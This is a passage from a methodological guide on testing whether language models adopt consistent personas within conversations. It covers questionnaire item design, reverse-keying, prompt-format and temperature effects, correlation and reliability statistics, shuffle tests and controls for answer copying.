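$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

If two questions have yes rates of 5% and 50%, the correlation between their answers can't exceed 0.23, even if every yes to the first comes with a yes to the second. Negative correlations have a different limit. Questions with yes rates of 34% and 66% can have a correlation as low as −1, but no higher than +0.52. A reasonable rule is to keep questions with yes rates between 20% and 80%, and to calculate both limits for each pair before calling a correlation small.

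Self-report scores vary much less between conversations for some models than for others. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports scores from about 20 conversations per model in which the model had only its default persona. After six turns, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.9 for GPT 5.1, 1.4 for Claude, 3.1 for DeepSeek and 4.2 for Gemini. A pool of items that works on Gemini may therefore yield very few usable ones on GPT 5.1. The researcher still has to look at each item, because answers to individual items can vary between conversations but cancel out in the total score.

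Researchers should choose questions using only their yes rates, not the correlations between answers. Ten questions already form 45 pairs, so a researcher who tries many questions and keeps the most strongly correlated ones will find "personas" even in random answers.

### Items that a persona would link

The items also need to be related without implying one another. "Do you enjoy parties?" and "Do you like going to parties?" will correlate in any model that avoids contradicting itself, whether or not it has a persona. Enjoying parties and talking to strangers on trains is a better pair, because the same kind of person often does both but can do either without the other. (The later section on coherence covers how to grade pairs by how strongly one answer implies the other.) The researcher should write down the expected sign of each correlation before collecting data, because it's too easy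 to invent a character afterwards who would have given those answers.

Standard personality questionnaires are a useful source of questions because decades of human data show which of their items correlate, but their wording often reveals what they measure. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open-source models questionnaires on values and on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Items meant to measure the same trait received similar scores, but the scores became less similar when the researchers rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious.

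They also measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to everyday requests, such as requests for advice. Human raters had already linked these replies to particular traits. On this measure, the agreement between items for the same trait disappeared. These results compare a model's scores on different items. They don't measure whether its answers vary together across conversations, so they don't show that a persona test on questionnaire items would fail. But they suggest that recognisable wording alone can make answers consistent, so concrete everyday choices are safer than statements like "I am outgoing".

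The test should include a few unrelated items as a negative control. If they correlate with the main items as strongly as the main items correlate with one another, something other than the expected persona, such as a general habit of saying yes, is producing the correlations. A persona could connect politics with food, so arbitrary choices, like a choice between two locker numbers, make better controls than questions that merely change the subject.

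### Forward and reverse-keyed wording

About half of the linked items should be reverse-keyed, so that copying an earlier answer lowers the correlation a persona would produce. Ready-made questionnaires don't always include enough reverse-keyed items. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models on several workplace questionnaires, and none of the 18 items in the work performance questionnaire is reverse-keyed.

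A reversed statement should describe the opposite preference without using "not". Answers to "I do not enjoy parties" depend on how the model handles negation as well as on the preference being measured, and a model that overlooks the "not" will look like one that copies its earlier answers. "I would rather spend the evening alone" avoids this problem.

Fresh conversations are also an easy way to check wording. If two questions are exact opposites, their yes rates should add up to about 100%. If 34% of conversations produce a yes to "Is a new restaurant a better choice than a familiar one?" and 85% produce a yes to the opposite question, the total of 119% suggests that the model tends to say yes regardless of the content.

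### What has to stay fixed

A test of whether a model settles into a persona by itself must use the same prompt in every conversation, and that prompt must not assign a persona. A prompt that varies between conversations can make the answers within a conversation correlate. In most published surveys of language models, researchers vary the prompt deliberately. They give the model a different profile in each conversation, with an age, an income and a political party, and ask it to answer as that person.

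The language should also stay the same. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested models that answered for the same respondents in Lithuanian and in English, and the answers to an item differed between the two languages by an average of 0.26 points on the rating scale.

The way the answer options are presented has larger effects. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python framework for giving questionnaires to language models and tests how fragile the answers are. When the options appeared in reverse order, only 50% of responses from Llama 3.3 70B and 8% from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were fully robust. Moving an option from first to last could make the smaller model choose it more than 20 times as often. These models are now old, and larger ones did better, but a researcher should check any new model for the same weakness.

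Shuffling the options removes the bias on average, provided the researcher shuffles them separately for each item. Suppose a model says yes 44% of the time when yes comes last and 24% of the time when it comes first. If half the conversations put yes last on every item and the other half put it first, any two items have a covariance of $0.25 \times 0.20^2 = 0.01$ and a correlation of about 0.04. Shuffling separately for each item reduces both to zero.

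The instructions should be short and not announce a survey. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares how people and models rate short descriptions of cases. The instructions for models leave out how many cases will follow and add a request to reply with only the number of the chosen answer. Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, still gave invalid replies much more often than chat models, and tended to list several options instead of choosing one. Chat models sometimes refused to judge. Refusals should count against a question during selection, because the conversations that contain them may differ from the rest in other ways.

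The model version must also stay the same. If a provider replaces the model halfway through data collection, and the yes rate on two items rises from 20% to 50%, the answers to those items will be correlated over the whole run even if each version answers at random, with no persona. The covariance is $0.25 \times 0.30^2 = 0.0225$ and the correlation is 0.10. Researchers should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, record the time of every request, and check that the correlations hold within each half of the run.

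Temperature changes both the split and the correlation. When the answer is a single token and only yes and no are in play, a temperature of $T$ turns a yes probability of $p$ into

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

The two-persona example had a yes rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.60 between the first two answers. The table shows what happens if the same model runs at other temperatures.

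| Temperature | Yes rate on the first item | Correlation between the first two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.34 |

At a temperature of zero, every first answer would be no, so there would be nothing to correlate. Lowering the temperature cannot create a correlation between independent answers, but it exaggerates one that already exists. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it samples from the model's own probabilities. If the model reasons before answering, the temperature also affects every token of the reasoning, and this formula no longer describes the result.

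### Three formats

Kreutner and colleagues distinguish three ways of presenting a questionnaire. The separate format, which they call single-item, puts each item in a fresh conversation. The sequential format asks one item per turn within a single conversation. The battery format lists all the items in one prompt and asks for all the answers in one reply. The table includes running times from their tests, in which Llama 3.3 70B answered 16 questions in three runs through 7,530 respondent profiles.

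| Format | What the model has seen before it answers item $i$ | Requests | Input tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | The prompt and item $i$ | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | The prompt, the earlier items with its answers, and item $i$ | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | The prompt, all 16 items, and its answers to the earlier ones | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

The separate format is the zero-correlation baseline because no answer can affect another, just as when the researcher deletes the earlier answers. *SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual practice of asking one question per prompt because it makes the answers independent, unlike those of a real survey respondent. That independence is a defect when simulating a survey, but a persona test needs a condition in which personas cannot produce any correlation.

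For the baseline, the researcher joins answers from separate conversations, one per item, into artificial records and treats each record as one respondent. With 1,000 records, about 95% of the correlations should fall between −0.06 and 0.06. If many more than 5% fall outside that range, something other than the conversation is linking the answers. Joining answers collected at about the same time helps reveal a change of model version halfway through data collection, which shuffling the answers first would hide.

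In the battery format, the model reads every question before it gives its first answer, so a ninth question about loneliness may affect its answer to a first question about parties. The later questions are the same in every conversation, so they can't directly create a correlation between answers, but they can change which personas are likely and how often the answers to each item split. In the sequential format, the model sees each question only when it is asked, so its first answer is the same kind of draw as in the separate format. The sequential format is therefore the better main test, and a battery is easy to add.

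In a simple persona mixture, a fixed share of conversations follows each persona, and each persona has a fixed chance of saying yes to each item. The overall yes rate for an item is then the same whether the model sees the item alone, in the seventh turn or in a battery, and only the correlations between answers should differ. A researcher who finds different yes rates can run an extra condition that shows the earlier questions without any answers. If the yes rate also changes in that condition, the questions themselves are responsible.

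The format changes the answers. Kreutner and colleagues asked ten models to rate 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), each time in the role of a real survey respondent. They compared the distribution of these ratings with that of the real respondents' ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 14.7 in the separate format, 14.2 in the sequential format and 13.6 in a battery. For the smallest Llama model, it was 27.5, 18.7 and 18.2, respectively. Gemma 3 4B matched the real respondents slightly less well in a battery than in the separate format.

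The clearest case was a question about feelings towards gay men and lesbians. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale when the model could see the other questions, but their correlation with the real respondents' ratings was 0.64 in all three formats. So a format can change how often a model gives each answer without making it much better or worse at telling respondents apart.

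### More questions, different answers

The best-known evidence that the number of questions matters comes from an earlier generation of models. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 items and started a fresh session for each batch. As the batches grew, scores moved towards what people consider desirable. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 with one question per prompt to 4.20 with twenty, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.2 human standard deviations.

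Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once, even when the prompt contained just one question. There were no earlier answers in that case, so recognition explains at least part of the shift better than the other possible cause, which is that a larger batch puts more of the model's own answers in the text.

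The effect persisted with paraphrased items, random order and temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Only reversing all the items clearly reduced it, from 0.81 to 0.38 points on average. Wording every item positively made little difference, so a tendency to agree can't explain all of it.

For a persona test, a uniform shift towards desirable answers mainly reduces the number of items on which answers vary between conversations. A shift that occurs in only some conversations is a greater danger. Suppose the questions look like a personality test in half of the conversations, and the yes rate on desirable items is 90% in those and 60% in the rest. Two such items would have a correlation of 0.12 across all the conversations, even with no difference in opinion between them. This could happen if the researcher drew a new set of items for each conversation, since some sets resemble a personality test more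 than others. Using the same items every time and changing only their order avoids most of this problem.

Newer models can still shift their answers substantially. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, once told to answer honestly and once told to make a really good impression. With ordinary rating scales, every model's scores moved in the desirable direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The experiment tested the effect of telling models to impress and did not vary the number of items, so it doesn't show whether a long questionnaire alone would still have the effect that Salecha and colleagues found.

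Okada and colleagues propose a remedy that is useful either way. They had two models rate how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, then paired statements about different traits with nearly equal ratings. The model being tested had to say which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The measured personalities matched the intended ones somewhat less closely, perhaps partly because 30 pairs yield half as many answers as 60 separate statements. A researcher using yes/no items can apply the same principle by choosing questions to which yes and no are equally respectable answers.

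In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) compared putting a whole questionnaire in one prompt with using a separate prompt for each item. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 users and asked for each user's answers to 60 Big Five items. For comparison, they repeated every test without the posts. The posts helped most when all the items were in one prompt. For example, they reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error on agreeableness from 1.33 points to 0.68. The gains were generally smaller with one item per prompt, where GPT-4's error on the same trait fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

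These errors measure the distance from the users' real scores, so they don't directly measure correlations within a conversation. The two prompts also required different kinds of output, a structured list and a single phrase, so it is hard to attribute the result to the number of items alone. Di Cursi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, and repeated runs were nearly identical. That suited their purpose, but it would leave a persona test with almost no variation to study.

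The evidence from more recent models also concerns accuracy. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-4.1 predict how real respondents answered four large surveys. Grouping related questions in one prompt improved accuracy in 46 of 48 comparisons. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy was highest with roughly 8 to 16 questions per prompt, then levelled off or dipped. They suggest that earlier answers help the model predict later ones. For example, a respondent's view of religion may help it predict their view of same-sex marriage. However, questions in the same prompt also shared examples of the respondent's real answers, which could explain some of the gain. Random groups did worse than related ones, so it matters which questions are grouped as well as how many.

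### A specimen of ten items

The ten questions below test for a persona that prefers either novelty or familiarity. They ask for advice because a chatbot may refuse to describe holidays it has never taken. Each has a yes/no answer, and neither answer is obviously more virtuous.

| | Item | Yes indicates | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should a diner choose an unfamiliar dish over an old favourite? | Novelty | A trivial choice, with little pressure to give responsible advice |
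| 2 | Is a week's holiday better spent in a favourite place than in a new one? | Familiarity | Reverse-keyed, on a different subject from item 1 |
| 3 | Should someone with a secure job move to an unfamiliar field for the same pay? | Novelty | Tests whether the pattern extends to serious decisions |
| 4 | Is rereading a beloved novel better than starting one by an unknown author? | Familiarity | Reverse-keyed, with no money or safety at stake |
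| 5 | Should a couple move to a city where they know nobody, if both can find work there? | Novelty | Adds a social cost that the other items lack |
| 6 | Is a fixed weekday routine better than deciding each day as it comes? | Familiarity | Reverse-keyed and the loosest link, since a tidy-minded persona could also say yes |
| 7 | Should a diner stick with an old favourite rather than try an unfamiliar dish? | Familiarity | Reverses item 1, so a model that takes account of its earlier answer should almost never say yes to both |
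| 8 | Is blue a better colour than green for the cover of a notebook? | Neither | Control involving taste but not novelty |
| 9 | Should a short story about a baker take place in March rather than October? | Neither | Control resembling an ordinary writing request |
| 10 | Is locker 48 a better choice than locker 63? | Neither | Control with almost no basis for a preference |

These are candidates, and a pilot in fresh conversations may well eliminate several. Item 3 is at risk because chat models tend to give cautious career advice, and item 10 because a model may always favour the same number. It helps to start with 30 or 40 candidates and keep a spare for each role in the table.

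The main run could consist of 1,000 conversations, each with all ten items asked one at a time in a new random order, at a temperature of 1 and without any mention of a survey. Another 1,000 fresh conversations per item would provide the baseline. The main run and the baseline would each take 10,000 requests, and 1,000 batteries, at one request each, would add only 1,000 more.

Items 1 to 6 form 15 pairs. A persona should produce positive correlations in the six pairs with the same keying and negative ones in the nine pairs with opposite keying. If half the conversations follow a persona that takes the novel option 80% of the time, and the rest follow one that takes it 20% of the time, the correlations are 0.36 and −0.36. The average over all 15 pairs is only −0.07, so a researcher who forgets to reverse the scores on items 2, 4 and 6 could miss a strong persona.

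## Measuring the correlation and its uncertainty

The analysis starts from a table with one row per conversation and one column per item, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each item keeps the same column even when its position in the conversation changes with shuffling. A refusal is an empty cell. Scoring refusals as noes would by itself create correlations, because some conversations contain more refusals than others.

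From this table, the researcher

1. reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that 1 always indicates the same side of the expected persona;
2. computes the correlation between every pair of columns, and the mean of these correlations;
3. adds up each row and compares the variance of the totals with the variance that independent answers would give;
4. shuffles the columns to see how large these figures get by chance;
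5. predicts half of each conversation's answers from the other half.

Reversing an answer means replacing $x$ with $1-x$, or with $6-x$ on a five-point scale. This step is easy to get wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) report in *Probable but Not Valid* that the first version of their earlier audit reversed the human answers to 13 items but not the models' answers. The audit scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's item correlations resembled the human ones. Correcting the mistake raised that score by a median of 0.37, and the model that had ranked first overall fell to tenth. They recommend checking an item whose answer is known in advance, such as "I usually resist new ideas", which most of their human respondents rejected.

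### Four ways of writing one quantity

The ordinary correlation between two yes/no items has a name of its own, the *phi coefficient*. If $n_{11}$ conversations have a yes to both items, $n_{00}$ have a no to both, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ have one of each, then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

In the two-persona example, about 250 of 1,000 conversations would have yes answers to both items, 570 would have no answers to both, and 90 would have each of the two mixed combinations. Phi is $(250 \times 570 - 90 \times 90)/(340 \times 660) = 0.60$. Because phi describes a single pair of items, it shows which items are correlated and in which direction.

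The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) summarizes the correlation among all the items in one number. The version called ICC(C,1) is the mean covariance between columns divided by the mean variance of a column, $\bar c / \bar v$. It estimates the share of the variation in a single answer that comes from differences between conversations. It almost equals the mean phi when the items have similar yes rates; otherwise, items answered mostly yes or mostly no count for less in the ICC than in the mean phi.

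Published ICCs often measure something other than the correlation of answers within one conversation, so it is important to check what the rows and columns were. For example, *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.958 and 0.954 for scores on two scales, from 200 written personas that gpt-oss-120b played on three occasions. The rows are the personas supplied in the prompt and the columns are the occasions, so the values mean that the same description leads to nearly the same score. The model received each item in a separate request, so no answer could have influenced another.

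*Cronbach's alpha* estimates how reliable the total of $k$ items is as a measure. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardised formula, where $\bar r$ is the mean inter-item correlation:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

The comparison of variances in step 3 comes down to the same information. If $T$ is a conversation's total and $v_i$ is the variance of column $i$, then

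$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\sum_i v_i} = 1 + (k-1)\,\frac{\bar c}{\bar v}.$$

This ratio is 1 when the answers are independent. The researcher should also plot the distribution of the totals, because two separate peaks can give the same ratio as one wide peak. A short list of personas describes only the two-peaked distribution well.

A high mean correlation, ICC, alpha and variance ratio together therefore count as one piece of evidence. The table gives the values for ten items under several processes.

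| Process | Mean correlation | Variance of totals, relative to independence | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two prompt wordings pooled, independent answers | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| Copying the last answer 60% of the time | 0.25 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| Two unrelated questions, each in five wordings | 0.27 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| Two personas | 0.60 | 6.4 | 0.94 |

### Why a high alpha does not show a persona

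In the fourth row, the model forms unrelated opinions on two questions in each conversation. Answers to rewordings of the same question correlate at 0.60, and answers to different questions correlate at 0. Alpha is still 0.78, a value that many researchers would accept for a questionnaire. Copying gives almost the same alpha when all items are keyed the same way.

*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* states that items must be consistent to measure a single trait, but that consistency isn't sufficient. Researchers often mistake consistency for proof of a single trait, even in studies of people. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* criticises a study that took alphas between 0.90 and 0.92 as a sign that its survey measured one construct. *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute* points out that a very high alpha can be a bad sign, because it may hide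 answers that depend directly on one another.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. The pooled prompts in the table have a mean correlation of 0.10, which gives an alpha of 0.52 with ten items but would give 0.81 with 40 and 0.92 with 100. A researcher could reach an excellent alpha just by adding questions, even if the answers were no more correlated.

AI systems can produce high alphas without a clear structure behind them. In the second experiment of *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), on conversational agents, alpha was 0.95 for conscientiousness and 0.97 for flexibility, but there was no stable factor structure, meaning the items did not group reliably into traits. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 47 text-generating models the profiles of real employees, the median alpha of the models' subscales was 0.88, compared with 0.81 for people. In their earlier audit, they treat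 an alpha above the human value as a fault, because it results from overly coherent answers.

The full set of correlations is more informative than any average of them. One summary is the share of variance that lies along a single direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the number of items. For the two personas, this share is 64%. For the two unrelated questions, two directions account for 34% each, which shows that the items split into two groups. A single strong direction still needs interpreting, because a habit of saying yes to everything would also produce one.

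### Shuffling the columns

Shuffling the answers shows how far the mean correlation can be from zero by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns each item's answers among the conversations, using a separate random order for each item. Every item keeps the same number of yeses, and any remaining correlation between items is due to chance.

The researcher then recomputes the mean correlation and repeats the whole procedure $K$ times. If $m$ of the shuffled tables have a mean correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

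$$p = \frac{m+1}{K+1}.$$

Adding 1 counts the real table as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can't be zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.0001. The same shuffles work for any other statistic, including the largest eigenvalue.

Chance values can be surprisingly high for complicated statistics. In their earlier audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the groupings of items in model answers with those in human answers, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the models averaged 0.859, but randomly relabelling the items gave an average of 0.764. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

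Simulated answers can match the human frequencies on each item without reproducing the human correlations between items, so the correlations need a separate test. The audit included artificial respondents whose answers were drawn independently for each item at the human frequencies. They matched the human answer distributions almost perfectly (0.997 out of 1), but the similarity of their item correlations to the human ones was 0.011.

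### How many conversations

With $n$ conversations, the correlation between two independent columns has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 200 conversations, this is 0.071, so a correlation has to be above about 0.14 or below about −0.14 to be significant at the 5% level. Ten items form 45 pairs, and about two of them will pass that threshold by chance even if all the items are independent.

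The mean of the 45 correlations is much more precise. When the answers are independent, the estimates for different pairs are uncorrelated, even if two pairs share an item. The standard error of the mean is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{200 \times 45}} \approx 0.0105.$$

With 200 conversations, about 95% of experiments on pure noise would give a mean correlation between −0.021 and 0.021. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error falls to 0.0047. Even 200 are enough to detect a weak overall correlation, but not to identify which pairs produce it.

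This formula only tests whether the correlation is zero. If there are personas, the uncertainty is larger, because a chance surplus of one persona moves all 45 correlations together. In the two-persona example with 200 conversations, the standard error is about 0.027, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.65.

A bootstrap can estimate this larger uncertainty. The researcher draws 200 rows at random from the table, allowing repeats, and recomputes the mean correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of these means is the standard error. The researcher must draw whole rows rather than single answers, because the conversation is the unit of sampling. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise resample whole respondents.

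Treating each answer as an independent observation makes results look much more certain than they are. Two hundred conversations of ten items give 2,000 answers. If these were independent, the overall yes rate of 34% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. With the two personas, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the 2,000 answers give only as much precision as about 310 independent ones.

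Extra items can't make up for too few conversations. Twenty conversations with 100 items each contain 2,000 answers, but only about six of the conversations would follow persona A, and that number could easily be four or eight.

### A false positive from pooled prompts

Suppose a researcher uses two wordings of the prompt, with 100 conversations each. The model has a 20% chance of saying yes to every item under one wording and a 50% chance under the other, and its answers are independent given the wording. The arithmetic is the same as for the change of model version in the previous section, so any two items have a correlation of about 0.10. With 200 conversations and ten items, this is more than nine standard errors from zero. The shuffling test would almost always reject the hypothesis that the columns are unrelated, and that result would be correct. But the correlation comes from the difference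 between the two wordings, not from anything the model did within a conversation.

The remedy is to compute the correlations separately for each wording and to shuffle answers only among conversations with the same wording. Both correlations in this example would then be close to zero. The same precaution applies to anything else that differs between conversations, such as the date or the provider.

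Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how large the effect can be in 14 "decision models", which return a separate probability distribution for each item instead of writing out answers. The distribution for one item depends little on the other items in the request, so the answers can barely influence one another. Yet when the researchers gave the models profiles of 100 different employees and rounded each distribution's average to a scale point, the median model had a mean inter-item correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the 263 human respondents. Without the profiles, answers drawn from the distributions had no correlation.

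In *Stable Personas*, some of the variance attributed to the conversation probably comes from the prompt format. In the second experiment, models with an assigned level of ADHD symptoms, or none, filled in the same questionnaire three times during a conversation. The statistical analysis attributed 90.8% of the variance in scores to the assigned persona, 0.7% to the prompt format and 5.5% to the conversation. But it made the same adjustment per format for all personas, so it couldn't account for formats affecting personas differently, as they did in the first experiment. There, a prompt with numerical ratings gave lower scores than a plain-text prompt for the moderate persona (15.1 against 21.1), but higher scores for the high-symptom persona (30.1 against 28.2).

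### False negatives

When yes rates are near 0% or 100%, the correlation can be small even if the personas differ a great deal. Suppose half the conversations follow a persona that says yes to each item 80% of the time, and the other half follow one that does so 20% of the time. The odds of a yes are 16 times as high for the first persona, and the correlation is 0.36. If the items rarely get a yes from either persona, with rates of 7.4% and 0.5%, the odds still differ by a factor of 16, but the correlation drops to 0.03.

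With 200 such conversations, each item would get about eight yeses, and on average fewer than one conversation would have a yes to both items in a given pair. The estimated correlation for that pair would be positive if at least one such conversation occurred and negative if none did.

The formula for phi divides by zero when an item has no variance. Software may drop the item without warning or report phi as zero, so the researcher should note every such item. In the tests by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the decision models with fully repeatable output gave the same 68 answers every time when given no profile. Rounded answers like these can't show whether a model has personas, because they don't vary between runs.

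Positive and negative correlations can also cancel out. In the specimen questionnaire, half of the six linked items are reverse-keyed, and both personas say yes to three of the six on average, so the total doesn't show the difference between them. Before the reverse-keyed items are aligned with the others, the mean correlation is only −0.07, and the variance of the totals is 0.64 times the value for independent answers, which could easily be mistaken for alternation. After alignment, the variance ratio is 2.8.

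Aligning the items doesn't help if the model's personas differ in a way the researcher didn't expect. The mean of the *squared* correlations is a useful second statistic because negative values can't cancel positive ones. It is about $1/n$ if answers are independent, or 0.001 for 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.13 in the unaligned example. If this statistic is far above its values in shuffled data while the mean correlation is near zero, the researcher can look at the signs, write down a new expectation and test it on fresh conversations. Reversing items to match the signs in the same data would make even noise look like a persona.

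### Predicting answers that the analysis has not seen

Held-out prediction, described earlier as a safeguard against using too many personas, means fitting the personas to some conversations and testing them on others. It is also a stricter test than checking whether the correlation is above zero.

The researcher fits a small number of personas to, say, 700 of 1,000 conversations, which gives each persona a share $\pi_k$ and a chance $p_{ki}$ of answering yes to item $i$. For each of the other 300 conversations, half of the items (the set $S$) serve to identify the persona:

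$$P(k \mid x_S) \propto \pi_k \prod_{i \in S} p_{ki}^{x_i}(1-p_{ki})^{1-x_i}.$$

The predicted chance of a yes to item $j$ in the other half is then $\sum_k P(k \mid x_S)\,p_{kj}$. The comparison forecast is the same for every conversation: the item's yes rate in the 700 training conversations.

One measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer. In the two-persona example with ten items, predicting from the item averages gives a Brier score of 0.224. Knowing five answers lowers the score to 0.095, close to the 0.090 possible if the persona were known. If the answers are noise, the fitted personas will predict no better than the item averages, and usually slightly worse, because they were fitted to chance patterns in the training data.

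Each half should contain items of both keyings. Items that imply one another, such as items 1 and 7 of the specimen questionnaire, belong in the same half, because predicting one from the other would show only that the model avoids contradicting itself. It is best to repeat the analysis with several splits of the items and average the results. Applying the whole procedure to shuffled tables shows how much improvement could arise by chance.

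Pooling prompts can be misleading here too, because a conversation's early answers indicate which wording it had. With the two wordings above, knowing the wording would reduce the Brier score by about 10%. The researcher should therefore compare against item averages calculated separately for each wording.

A forecast can contain information and still do worse than item averages. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the 14 decision models on how well they forecast the answers of the real employees whose profiles they had read. All 14 did worse than the answer frequencies of other employees, by 6% to 55%, but the models ranked the employees about as well as a regression on the same profiles did. Their average forecasts were off, and they exaggerated the differences between people. Blending the forecasts with the answer frequencies closed most of the gap.

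Personas fitted to too few conversations can exaggerate differences in the same way. Before concluding that one half of a conversation carries no information about the other, the researcher should try blending the predictions with the item averages, using a weight chosen on the training conversations.

### Reading the results together

In the table below, "near zero" means within the range of values from the shuffled tables. The separate-format baseline is the set of artificial records made by combining answers from different conversations.

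| Mean correlation after alignment | What else the data show | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Squared correlations also within the shuffled range | Noise, or personas that barely differ on these items |
| Near zero | Squared correlations well above the shuffled range | A pattern with unexpected signs, or a mistake in the keying |
| Undefined or very unstable | Yes rates close to 0% or 100% | No test yet; the items need replacing |
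| Clearly negative | Variance of totals below its value for independent answers | Alternation, or a mistake in the keying |
| Clearly positive | The separate-format baseline is positive too, or the correlation disappears within each prompt wording | Something outside the conversation varies |
| Clearly positive | The unrelated control items correlate just as strongly | Copying, or a general habit of saying yes |
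| Clearly positive | No gain in held-out prediction | A few closely related pairs, or too little data to fit the personas |
| Clearly positive | Better held-out prediction, controls near zero | A persona, or pressure to agree with earlier answers |

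## Ruling out copying, anchoring and order effects

The researcher changes the form of the items but not their meaning, to separate the effect of a persona from other influences such as a repeated letter, a repeated digit or the order of the questions. Correlations that come from a persona should remain after the change, while those that come from these other influences should disappear or change sign.

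### Copying a digit

Answer anchoring is the tendency to repeat an earlier answer's letter, number or scale point, whatever the new item means. Language models readily continue patterns, so after a run of 4s a model may answer 4 again.

Suppose a model rates "I enjoy parties" and the reverse-keyed "I would rather spend the evening alone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In half the conversations it follows a sociable persona that rates the first statement 4 or 5 and the second 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. In the other half it follows a solitary persona with the opposite ratings. Each statement then has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.5. Each persona's average rating is 1.5 points from the overall mean, on opposite sides for the two statements, so the covariance is $-1.5^2 = -2.25$ and the correlation is $-2.25/2.5 = -0.90$.

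Suppose there is no persona. The model draws its first rating at random from 1, 2, 4 and 5, then repeats that digit 60% of the time and otherwise draws again. The correlation is +0.60. Copying often produces two 5s in one conversation, which these personas never produce.

A model could do both, copying with probability $c$ and otherwise answering in persona. The raw correlation is then $c - 0.9(1-c)$ for a pair of items with opposite keying and $c + 0.9(1-c)$ for a pair with the same keying. Half their sum is the part due to copying, and half their difference is the part due to personas.

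| Process | Same keying | Opposite keying | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas only | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Copying 60% of the time, no persona | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Personas, with copying 30% of the time | 0.93 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

With real data, the researcher would average over all pairs of each kind before aligning the reverse-keyed items. The split is exact only when the items have similar distributions of answers. Half the sum also includes any general tendency to agree that varies in strength between conversations. Half the difference also includes any pressure to keep answers consistent in meaning with earlier ones, which needs separate controls.

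### Letters, positions and scales

When a model answers yes by choosing option B, it could later repeat the meaning (yes), the letter (B) or the position (second in the list). Assigning the letters at random, separately for each item, breaks the link between letter and meaning. The researcher can then score the same answers once by meaning and once by letter. Letter copying adds no correlation when answers are scored by meaning, because a repeated B means yes only half the time, and a persona adds none when they are scored by letter. Listing option B first on half the items separates letter from position in the same way.

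The best-known evidence on option labels is now dated. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from a US census survey. All the models were biased in how often they chose the option labelled A, and the bias remained substantial when A was not listed first. When averaged over the possible orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to evenly spread, regardless of the question.

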